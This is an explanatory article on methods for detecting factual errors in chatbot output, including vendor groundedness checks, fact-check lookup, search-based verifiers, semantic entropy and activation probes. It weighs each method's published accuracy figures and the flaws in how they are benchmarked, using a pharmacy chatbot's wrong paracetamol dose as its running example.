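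Precision would also be much lower in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote the statements for the test and made half of them wrong. A precision of 79% at 95% sensitivity implies that the default model flags about a quarter of the correct statements. If only 10% of statements were wrong, its precision would fall to about 29%.

For GPT-4.1, precision is the same at 80%, 90% and 95% sensitivity. This suggests that its confidence scores cluster around a few values, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms may help little until the check misses more than a fifth of the errors.

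Adding more files can make the check less accurate. When OpenAI repeated the test with collections from 1 MB to 105 MB, the default model's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.802. This was the largest drop of any model tested, although the documentation calls the model "relatively stable". GPT-5 mini's fell only from 0.939 to 0.909. OpenAI attributes the decline to irrelevant documents in the search results. A pharmacy would probably do better with a small collection of current leaflets than with its entire archive.

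If the judge's reply is malformed, the library records no flag and a confidence of zero, so the answer passes as if the check had found nothing wrong. A developer should look for the accompanying error message and treat such answers as unchecked.

### NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's free toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, lets developers choose among several checkers. Besides the yes-or-no judge and the repeated-question check, it can call AlignScore or Lynx, a detector from Patronus AI, which has 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. NVIDIA warns that the judge's performance depends heavily on how well the chosen language model follows instructions, and recommends a purpose-built detector for models that don't do so reliably.

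The toolkit handles one kind of failure more cautiously than OpenAI's library. If a judge model reaches its output limit while reasoning, before giving a verdict, the toolkit scores the answer zero and blocks it. A developer who sets the limit too low could therefore block correct answers.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a test on 100 correct answers from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions with supporting passages, and 100 wrong answers made for the test. The results are from November 2023, except Gemini's, which are from March 2024.

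| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 93% | 92% | 92.5% | 705 ms |
| AlignScore, large version | 90% | 87% | 88.5% | 46 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 76% | 82.5% | 435 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 69% | 92% | 80.5% | 189 ms |

The last two models differ by two points in overall accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct missed 31 of the 100 wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 11 and rejected more correct ones. For a pharmacy, the kind of mistake matters more than the gap in accuracy.

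These figures probably overstate performance on real answers. AlignScore's accuracy was 88.5% in NVIDIA's test, but its balanced accuracy was only 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact, where nearly all the claims are real model output. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same in NVIDIA's test because half the answers are wrong. The speed reported for AlignScore also excludes network delay.

### The services compared

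| Service | Evidence needed | Unit checked | Output | Languages | Latency | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft groundedness detection (preview) | Up to 55,000 characters | Whole text, with unsupported parts listed | Yes or no, and share of text unsupported | English | No figure for this check | None |
| Google check grounding | Up to 200 passages | Sentence | Support score and citations | Not stated | Under 500 ms | None |
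| Amazon contextual grounding | Up to 100,000 characters, and the user's question | Whole answer | Grounding and relevance scores | English, French and Spanish in Classic; those of Amazon's Standard content filters in Standard | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Files in a vector store | Whole text, with wrong statements listed on request | Flag and confidence score | Not stated | 7 seconds (median, default model) | AUROC of 0.876 with default model |
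| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Retrieved passages | Whole answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Depends on the checker | 23 to 705 ms in old tests | 80.5% to 92.5% in old tests |

For a pharmacy, Google's check has the most useful output, because it can score each sentence separately, so the developer can apply a stricter threshold to sentences about doses. Amazon's check is the only one that scores relevance. But neither company publishes evidence of how often its scores are right, so these advantages could be of little use in practice.

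### What the customer has to measure

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Content Safety explains that it gives no general accuracy figure because performance depends on the customer's use and data. The note discusses filters for harmful content such as hate and violence, but the same reasoning applies to groundedness. This is a good reason for customers to run their own tests, but a weaker one for publishing no results, since a vendor could report results on a public dataset such as RAGTruth and describe its limits.

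A customer needs to know the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use, and the base rate of errors in its chatbot's answers. It should measure these on real output, labelled by someone who can recognise a dangerous error. It should also report results for doses and other high-severity claims separately, because a detector that misses half the wrong doses could still have a good average if it catches every wrong date.

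Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category, which is enough to identify a very poor detector but not to measure sensitivity precisely. If a detector catches 45 of 50 wrong claims, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wrong claims, a customer would need to see it catch every one of about 300 randomly sampled wrong claims. If 1% of the chatbot's claims are wrong, the customer would have to label about 30,000 claims to find that many.

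Few pharmacies could afford this. They could add constructed errors, for example by changing the numbers in correct answers, but a detector may find these easier to catch than real mistakes. Constructed errors are better suited to routinely testing that the service still works. Sending the 8 g answer every day, in a short and a long version, would reveal a broken connection, a changed setting or a length bug like the one J C found.

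### Which published scores can be compared

Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, has a rule for deciding when two published scores are comparable. Its any-guardrail library gives developers a common way to use different detectors, and includes a registry of their test results. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that each score has a "comparison cohort", a record of how the test was done. Software places two scores in the same column only if all of these match:

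- the dataset and its exact version
- the meaning of the labels, such as which answer counts as "wrong"
- the measure, such as F1 or AUROC
- the rule for choosing the threshold
- the program that ran the test

The threshold rule matters because a score at a fixed threshold of 0.5 isn't comparable with one at the threshold that gave the best result. The registry also shows a missing score as a dash instead of a zero, so an untested detector doesn't appear to have failed.

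Under this rule, OpenAI's AUROC of 0.876 and NVIDIA's accuracy of 92.5% can't be ranked against each other, because they are different measures taken on different datasets, and only accuracy depends on a threshold. The accuracy column in the comparison table therefore lists the vendors' published figures without ranking them.

The registry records whether each figure comes from a publication or from Mozilla.ai's own tests, and can mark detectors trained on the test data. Its example is the software company deepset's detector for malicious instructions hidden in prompts, which has an F1 of 0.91 on a dataset that deepset also used for training. Such a score may reflect exposure to the examples more than an ability to handle new ones. Matching cohorts make a comparison fair, but the detector that scores higher on financial filings could still be worse at checking medicine leaflets.

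## Checking claims against the web and published fact-checks

A detector without a source document has to find its own evidence. It can search a database of fact-checks published by journalists, or it can search the web and have a language model weigh the results. The database is cheap to use and its verdicts come from people, but it contains very few of the statements chatbots make.

### Looking up published fact-checks

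Fact-checking organisations can add hidden tags called ClaimReview to their articles so that software can read which claim an article checks and what the verdict is. According to *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the system has been in use since 2015 and has produced over 200,000 fact-checks.

Developers can search these articles through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, which takes text or an image and returns matching claims. According to Google's *REST Resource*, each result contains the claim, who made it, the date, and the publisher, link and rating of every article that reviewed it. Publishers choose their own ratings. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, has six, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a developer has to decide which of them should trigger a flag.

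Google (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would stop displaying ClaimReview verdicts in its search results, saying that the feature was uncommon there and no longer added much. Full Fact objected that people in the EU had seen such fact-checks over 120 million times in six months of 2024. The change doesn't affect uses of ClaimReview tags outside Search, and Google still offers the API. But publishers now have less reason to add the tags, and fewer of them are publishing fact-checks. Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and only 10 started.

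Even a growing database would rarely contain a claim that a model has just invented. Over ten years, 200,000 fact-checks is about 55 a day worldwide. A biography written by ChatGPT contains about 35 claims, so a day's work by every fact-checker using the tags would cover fewer than two biographies. Fact-checkers also choose claims that many people have heard, which excludes newly invented ones. Their choices vary, too. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) cites a study in which only 6.5% of claims matched between PolitiFact and Snopes, another American site, from 2016 to 2022.

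A fact-check also has to address the same claim, not just the same subject. Fact-checkers have debunked a rumour that paracetamol tablets marked P/500 contain a deadly virus, but their articles don't help with a false limit of 8 g. *CrowdChecked* (2022) gives the example of a fact-check on whether the US senator Mitch McConnell refused to join debates with female moderators, which can't be used to check a different claim about him. Full Fact has built software to identify matching claims. An earlier version compared the meaning of two sentences and the people, organisations and numbers in them, and a newer one adds a generative model that needs fewer training examples.

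Lookup is therefore most useful for well-known rumours that a chatbot might repeat. An empty result shows only that nobody has published a matching fact-check, so a system shouldn't count it as a pass.

### ClaimBuster

ClaimBuster, the University of Texas system that selects sentences for human fact-checkers, works on an earlier step. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), trained it on sentences from US presidential debates, which people had sorted into three classes:

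| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Not factual | "But I think it's time to talk about the future." |
| Factual but unimportant | "Next Tuesday is Election day." |
| Worth checking | "He voted against the first Gulf War." |

The score is the estimated probability that a sentence belongs in the last class. When the classifier put a sentence there, it was right 72% of the time, and it found 67% of the sentences that belonged there. In the 2016 primary debates, sentences that CNN chose to check had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The ranking was weaker on Twitter. Of 1,000 tweets, 39 were worth checking, and only 19 of those were among the 100 with the highest scores.

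The ClaimBuster team has since moved to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and released the code, data and an API, as described in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims*. The project's website also has a claim-checking page that shows results from Google's fact-check API, knowledge databases and a web search.

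A chatbot's developer could use such a score to decide which sentences to check with an expensive search. But the score estimates whether the public would want to know if a sentence is true, not how likely it is to be false or how much harm it could do. Journalists would have no interest in a dose that a chatbot recommended to one customer, so a pharmacy would need a classifier trained on chatbot answers labelled by how severe the harm could be.

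### How a search-based checker works

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses a language model and Google Search. SAFE set the pattern for many later systems.

1. The model splits an answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours" would become "Adults should not take more than 8 g of paracetamol in 24 hours."
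3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query based on what it has learned, up to five in total.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

For the pharmacy chatbot's answer, this procedure could flag the dangerous claim and pass the harmless one, which a comparison with the leaflet can't do. A search would probably find the NHS limit of eight tablets, which contradicts the 8 g limit, and a history of the drug that confirms the 1956 date.

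Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts on about 16,000 facts with the human verdicts that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the human annotators on 72% of the facts. Wei's team then rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 cases and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

The first version of the paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI, objected that beating crowd workers is different from beating professional fact-checkers. The comparison was also uneven, because Min and colleagues had asked their annotators whether Wikipedia supported each fact, while both SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use all of Google. Some of the answers counted as human mistakes may have been correct based on Wikipedia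 alone.

If SAFE was wrong in 24% of its disagreements with the annotators, and disagreements made up 28% of the facts, it was wrong on about 7% of all facts, plus any where it and the annotators made the same mistake. At that rate, SAFE would give at least two wrong verdicts on a typical biography.

Later researchers have made the procedure cheaper. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead of Google and reported little effect on the results. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts, the ones a detector would flag, correlated less closely, at 0.82. The two systems could also produce similar counts while flagging different facts.

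*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses a model with only 4 billion parameters to plan queries, summarise the pages it finds, search again if necessary and give a verdict. It scored 76.4% on AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, and beat earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Careful searching can evidently make up for a small model, although nearly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

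### RealTiCheck and claims from the last 24 hours

Old claims are an easier test for a fact-checking system than new ones, because more evidence about them has had time to appear online, sometimes including the fact-check itself. Arya and colleagues tested their system, RealTiCheck, on both. It searches for news about a claim, has language models judge each article, and combines the judgements into a verdict of supported or not supported.

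RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a system can't do well by recognising only the more common class. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

For the second test, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. These were public claims, not statements written by a language model, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

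RealTiCheck has an adjustable threshold for how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system rates it as supported. At a threshold of 75%, fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" ratings. At 25%, it had its best balance between precision and sensitivity for supported claims, with an F1 of 0.83. F1 reached 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the apparent errors may involve claims that professionals also find hard to judge.

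A system with 88% precision can help a newsroom decide what to investigate next. It would be a poor filter for medical advice, because even at the strict setting about one in eight of the claims it passed lacked support.

### OpenAI's check of real ChatGPT answers

The judge model that OpenAI used to find major and minor errors for the GPT-5 system card is also a web-based checker. The models being tested could browse the web too. OpenAI gives these results from August 2025 for answers to typical ChatGPT prompts:

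| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Even the best of these models made a major error in about one in 21 answers. gpt-5-main gave fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may explain part of its improvement on major errors, but they can't explain its lower share of wrong claims. All four models are much older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

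To validate the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the judge had extracted. They agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more genuine errors than the people did. This is similar to the result for SAFE and has a similar weakness, since the judge's developer decided who was right. The test also covered only claims the judge had extracted, so it couldn't reveal any the judge had missed.

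The 75% agreement figure probably doesn't describe ordinary traffic. If the judge and the people each marked 10% of claims as wrong, they would agree on at least 80% of all claims, even if they never marked the same one. Either the sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims, or the people marked far more errors than the rates in the table suggest. In both cases, 4.8% is better read as an estimate from one imperfect judge than as a count of known errors. The large gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is more reliable, provided the judge was equally strict with both.

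OpenAI used a different procedure for questions from two public test sets. The company's o3 model graded its own answers and those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking. It listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them online in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

### Full Fact's public benchmark

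Full Fact argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework" and has started a public benchmark. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises to publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

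Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers.

The benchmark grades chatbots rather than detectors, and its 22 mostly British questions can't represent everything people ask. Its daily answers could still make a good test for a detector. When a chatbot answers the same question correctly on one day and wrongly on another, the two answers may have nearly the same wording, so a detector would have to find the actual error rather than rely on differences in wording.

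### When the search finds nothing

SAFE labels a fact "not supported" whether the search results contradict it or don't mention it. Some commercial services separate the two cases. The data company Webz.io's service, documented in *Facts Check API*, returns "Verified", "False" or "Unverified", and uses "Unverified" only when the search finds no references on the claim. The developer still has to decide how to handle unverified claims.

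When a search finds no support for a claim, that is stronger evidence of an error if people have written a lot about the subject. In a hypothetical example, 10% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and a search finds apparent support for 10% of the wrong claims. The table shows what follows when a search finds no support.

| Subject | Correct claims for which a search finds support | Chance that a claim is wrong if the search finds no support |
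|---|---|---|
| Well documented, such as common medicines | 95% | 67% |
| Obscure, such as a village's history | 30% | 12.5% |

A paracetamol dose that no web source supports is probably wrong, but the chatbot may have learned an unsupported date in a village's history from a book. A single rule for unverified claims would therefore be too lenient on medicines or too strict on local history. The harm an error could cause also matters, since even a 12.5% chance of error is far too high for a dangerous claim.

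### When sources conflict

Arya and colleagues found that a majority vote among the sources often gave worse results than an adjustable threshold. A vote gives every page equal weight, and if the only options are "supports" and "doesn't support", a page that doesn't mention the claim counts against it. If the claim is about a drug dose, one warning from a medicines regulator should outweigh nine blog posts. A cautious system would flag the claim whenever a trusted source contradicts it, even if most pages agree with it.

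Sources can also disagree because each is right about a different case. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot about charges, and it answers that NHS prescriptions are free. That is true in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but most adults under 60 in England have to pay. A search will find official pages supporting both answers, and counting them won't help because the right answer depends on where the customer lives. Full Fact found this mistake in several chatbots, and a judge model could easily repeat it. The detector should get the customer's location before it searches, or else flag that the answer doesn't say where it applies.

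Outdated pages cause a similar conflict. If a fee rose last month, most pages on the web may still list the old amount, and a majority vote across pages would reject the correct answer. Comparing publication dates helps, although a recent article can still contain an old figure.

### When sources copy one another

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each of five websites has a 20% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If they did their research separately, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. If four of them copied the fifth, the search results would show all five in agreement, but all five would be wrong 20% of the time.

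Some false claims are copied across the web deliberately. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' performance is mildly encouraging for search-based detectors, which often combine a search engine with a language model. But these detectors start from the search engine's results and depend on the judge model to recognise the propaganda.

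Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from giving misinformation. In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the claims.

The detector can also mistake the model's own errors for evidence. If a website publishes the chatbot's false 8 g limit without disclosing that the chatbot was its only source, a later search may find that page and the detector may treat it as support. Repeating the search won't help, and neither will a stronger judge model if the page looks respectable and no other result contradicts it.

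The simplest defence is to search only a short list of trusted sites. For a pharmacy, these could be the NHS, the medicines regulator and the manufacturers' leaflets. The restriction removes most copies but leaves more claims without evidence. The benefit outweighs the loss for doses of common medicines, because official sites cover them thoroughly. A general chatbot gets questions on too many subjects for any short list, so its detector will either leave more claims unverified or use more doubtful sources.

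## Detecting errors from the generating model's own signals

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, either by asking it the same question several times or by reading its internal values as it generates text. They use no outside evidence, which makes them attractive for obscure subjects, where a search finds little. Like NVIDIA's repeated-question check, they can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

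### Asking the model again

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then picking one, usually with some randomness. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a". Messi is famous, so a model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model gives many professions about the same probability, and the one it picks is probably wrong.

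A detector can treat low probabilities as a warning, but some APIs return only text. SelfCheckGPT therefore has the model answer the same question 20 more times, with more randomness, and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new one. In one version, a judge model decides whether the new answer supports the sentence, and the score is the share that don't:

inconsistency = answers that don't support the sentence / all new answers

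Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has no leaflet and gives the paracetamol limit as 8 g. If 14 of the 20 new answers give 4 g and the rest give 8 g, the sentence scores 0.70. The sentence about 1956, though true, could score even higher because most answers about dosage wouldn't mention the date. Another version uses an inference classifier and leaves the "neutral" label out of the calculation, so an answer that omits a detail doesn't automatically count against that detail.

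Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.83, and Marín gives SelfCheckGPT's result as 0.93. Both figures look high partly because so many sentences were wrong that random guessing would score 0.73.

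### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between the meanings of answers instead of their wording.

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "4 g" and "4,000 mg" should end up in one group.
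3. A program calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group and log is the natural logarithm.

The full method calculates p from the token probabilities. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of answers in each group. If seven answers give a limit of 4 g and three give 8 g, then

H = −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

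| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten give 4 g | 0 | Right |
| Seven give 4 g, three give 8 g | 0.61 | Right |
| Three give 4 g, seven give 8 g | 0.61 | Wrong |
| Ten give 8 g | 0 | Wrong |

A model that always gives the lethal limit gets the same score as one that always gives the correct limit. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they designed the method for "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, not for errors a model has learned from its training data. The method would also miss a misprint in a leaflet, because all ten answers would copy it. Chance can also hide an error. If a model gives 8 g 90% of the time, all ten answers will agree on 8 g in about 35% of tests.

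Grouping can also cause false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged them as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer. The researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors when given them, so the result may not apply to chatbots that answer from documents.

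Long answers take more work to check. The system splits the answer into claims, writes questions that would be answered by each claim, and has the model answer each question three more times. A biography with 35 claims would need at least 105 extra answers.

Semantic entropy may also fail on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Asking the model to assess its own answer worked best of the six methods tested, but its AUROC was only 0.69.

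### Training a probe

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. The simplest kind uses logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations from one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is false. A developer trains the probe in four steps:

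1. Collect statements that people have labelled as true or false.
2. Run each statement through the language model and save the activations at its last token.
3. Adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.
4. Test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The language model doesn't change. Each use of the probe takes only one multiplication per activation and a sum, so it adds almost no computation to generating text.

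Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced an influential probe called SAPLMA. It passes a language model's activations through three small layers of artificial neurons before the final logistic step, although later researchers also used a plain logistic version. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that Azaria and Mitchell tried activations from five layers of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

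### Flagging invented names as the model writes

SAPLMA gives one score per statement. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. The probes are trained to detect invented "entities", such as names, dates and citations.

Open models wrote long, detailed answers to provide training examples. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

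The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The stronger probe uses adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model. The adapters can change the model's output, so training penalises such changes.

| Method | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Logistic probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 |

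The medical result is encouraging because the training data didn't include that dataset. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that probes on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, beat measures based on token probabilities.

Even so, Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for real products. The best ones catch about 70% of invented entities while flagging 10% of real ones. If 10% of the entities in an answer were invented, about 44% of the flags would be right. In another test, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score was too high. Reducing errors substantially this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

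The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system missed 19% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be correct, and some of their apparent successes may be errors copied from Claude.

Errors that wrongly connect real things are harder for this approach to detect. The false 8 g limit for paracetamol contains no invented entity, because the drug and the quantity are both real. However, the logistic probe also detected wrong answers to maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.86, although its training included no maths, so it may have learned to recognise more than invented names.

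### What access each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Can a closed model's customer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, or semantic entropy from counts | The text of several extra answers | Yes, but each answer costs time and money |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Only if the API returns them |
| Probe on the model that wrote the text | Activations, and labelled examples for training | Usually not |
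| Probe on a different, open model | The finished text, and a computer to run the open model | Yes |

Users of a closed model normally can't access its activations, and sometimes can't get its token probabilities either. GPT-4's API didn't provide these probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the version of semantic entropy that counts answers.

When a closed model's own signals are unavailable, an open model can read its text instead. Manakul and colleagues found that token probabilities from LLaMA, an early open model, were a noticeably worse guide to GPT-3's errors than GPT-3's own. Probes transfer better. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. But all five models were open, and probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because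 a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some correct facts. A pharmacy using one of the strongest closed models might therefore get many false alarms.

### Answers leaked into the test prompts

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared methods more broadly in *PARALLAX* (May 2026) and concluded that faulty tests explain much of the reported progress. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other open models.

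In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a wrong one, so differences in wording could reveal which was which. To measure this leak, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a score from the word overlap between the two answers, without using the language model. The score's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

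A probe that does well on prewritten answers may only be detecting their wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, which measures how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

They describe the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated text with no answer in the prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

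| Method | Trained on labelled errors? | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance across ten answers | Yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MIND and HaloScope | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word overlap | No | 0.77 | Not given |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's full results don't entirely support their conclusions that DRIFT and SAPLMA are the only consistently reliable probes, that methods without labels stay near chance on HaluBench, and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Several methods without labels scored 0.67 on HaluBench, which is weak but better than chance. On RAGTruth, activation variance scored 0.78 and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39. Unless the 0.78 is a misprint, at least one method does detect errors in RAGTruth.

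The 0.91 on HaluBench is also less impressive than it looks. The word-overlap score reached 0.77, so wording alone may reveal many of the errors, although a diagram in the same paper puts that score at about 0.50. PARALLAX attributes the labels to an automatic judge from Patronus AI, and a probe could learn that judge's mistakes. Marín instead lists HaluBench among the datasets for which a model was instructed to write false answers. If he is right, the probes may be detecting traces of that instruction. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets, so what it learned didn't transfer well.

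The failures on RAGTruth may also be weak evidence against the probes. Its labels mark ungrounded statements, some of which may be true, and a probe that detects falsehood could miss the true ones. The labels also predate Llama-3.3-70B, so that model can't have written the labelled answers. This probably matters less, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on other models' text.

Nor does PARALLAX refute semantic entropy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probes that predict semantic entropy from activations, not the original calculation from ten answers.

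Activation variance can miss errors that a model makes consistently. In one result on TruthfulQA, it had an AUROC of 0.27, far worse than guessing. The wrong answers there are popular myths, and the model's activations varied little when it repeated them, so the detector rated the myths as safer than true answers.

### Misleading grades

A test of a detector can also mislabel answers. Many studies use ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and count any answer that scores below 0.3 as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below this limit, whether or not they were correct. A detector could therefore do well in such a test just by flagging long answers.

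The team compared ROUGE with human judgements of 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as wrong really were wrong. The figure for a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, was 74%. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE fails in general.

Janiak and colleagues then used the judge to regrade existing tests. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's own words were, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. They call this a 45.9% drop, but they divided by the new score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less on the same questions, from 0.84 to 0.73. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76.

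Answer length detected errors almost as well as semantic entropy. In tests where the prompt included sample answers, the average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama the figures were 0.72 and 0.77. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length provides some information, but a pharmacy can't rely on it because a wrong instruction such as "Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours" is exactly as long as the correct version.

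### A newer detector with strong results

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, still report strong results. Their detector consistently beat 11 others on 10 benchmarks and 9 models. It combines signs of two problems: gaps in what the model has learned, and small disturbances that grow as it reasons through a long answer. The score is

det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K is a table of numbers describing how similarly the model would learn from slightly different inputs. Its determinant, det(K), is meant to measure how well the model can represent the right answer. σ_max is the most that one step of generating text can amplify a disturbance, and κ is larger when K is less stable. The formula is puzzling because a higher det(K) is supposed to be good and a higher σ_max bad, yet both raise the score.

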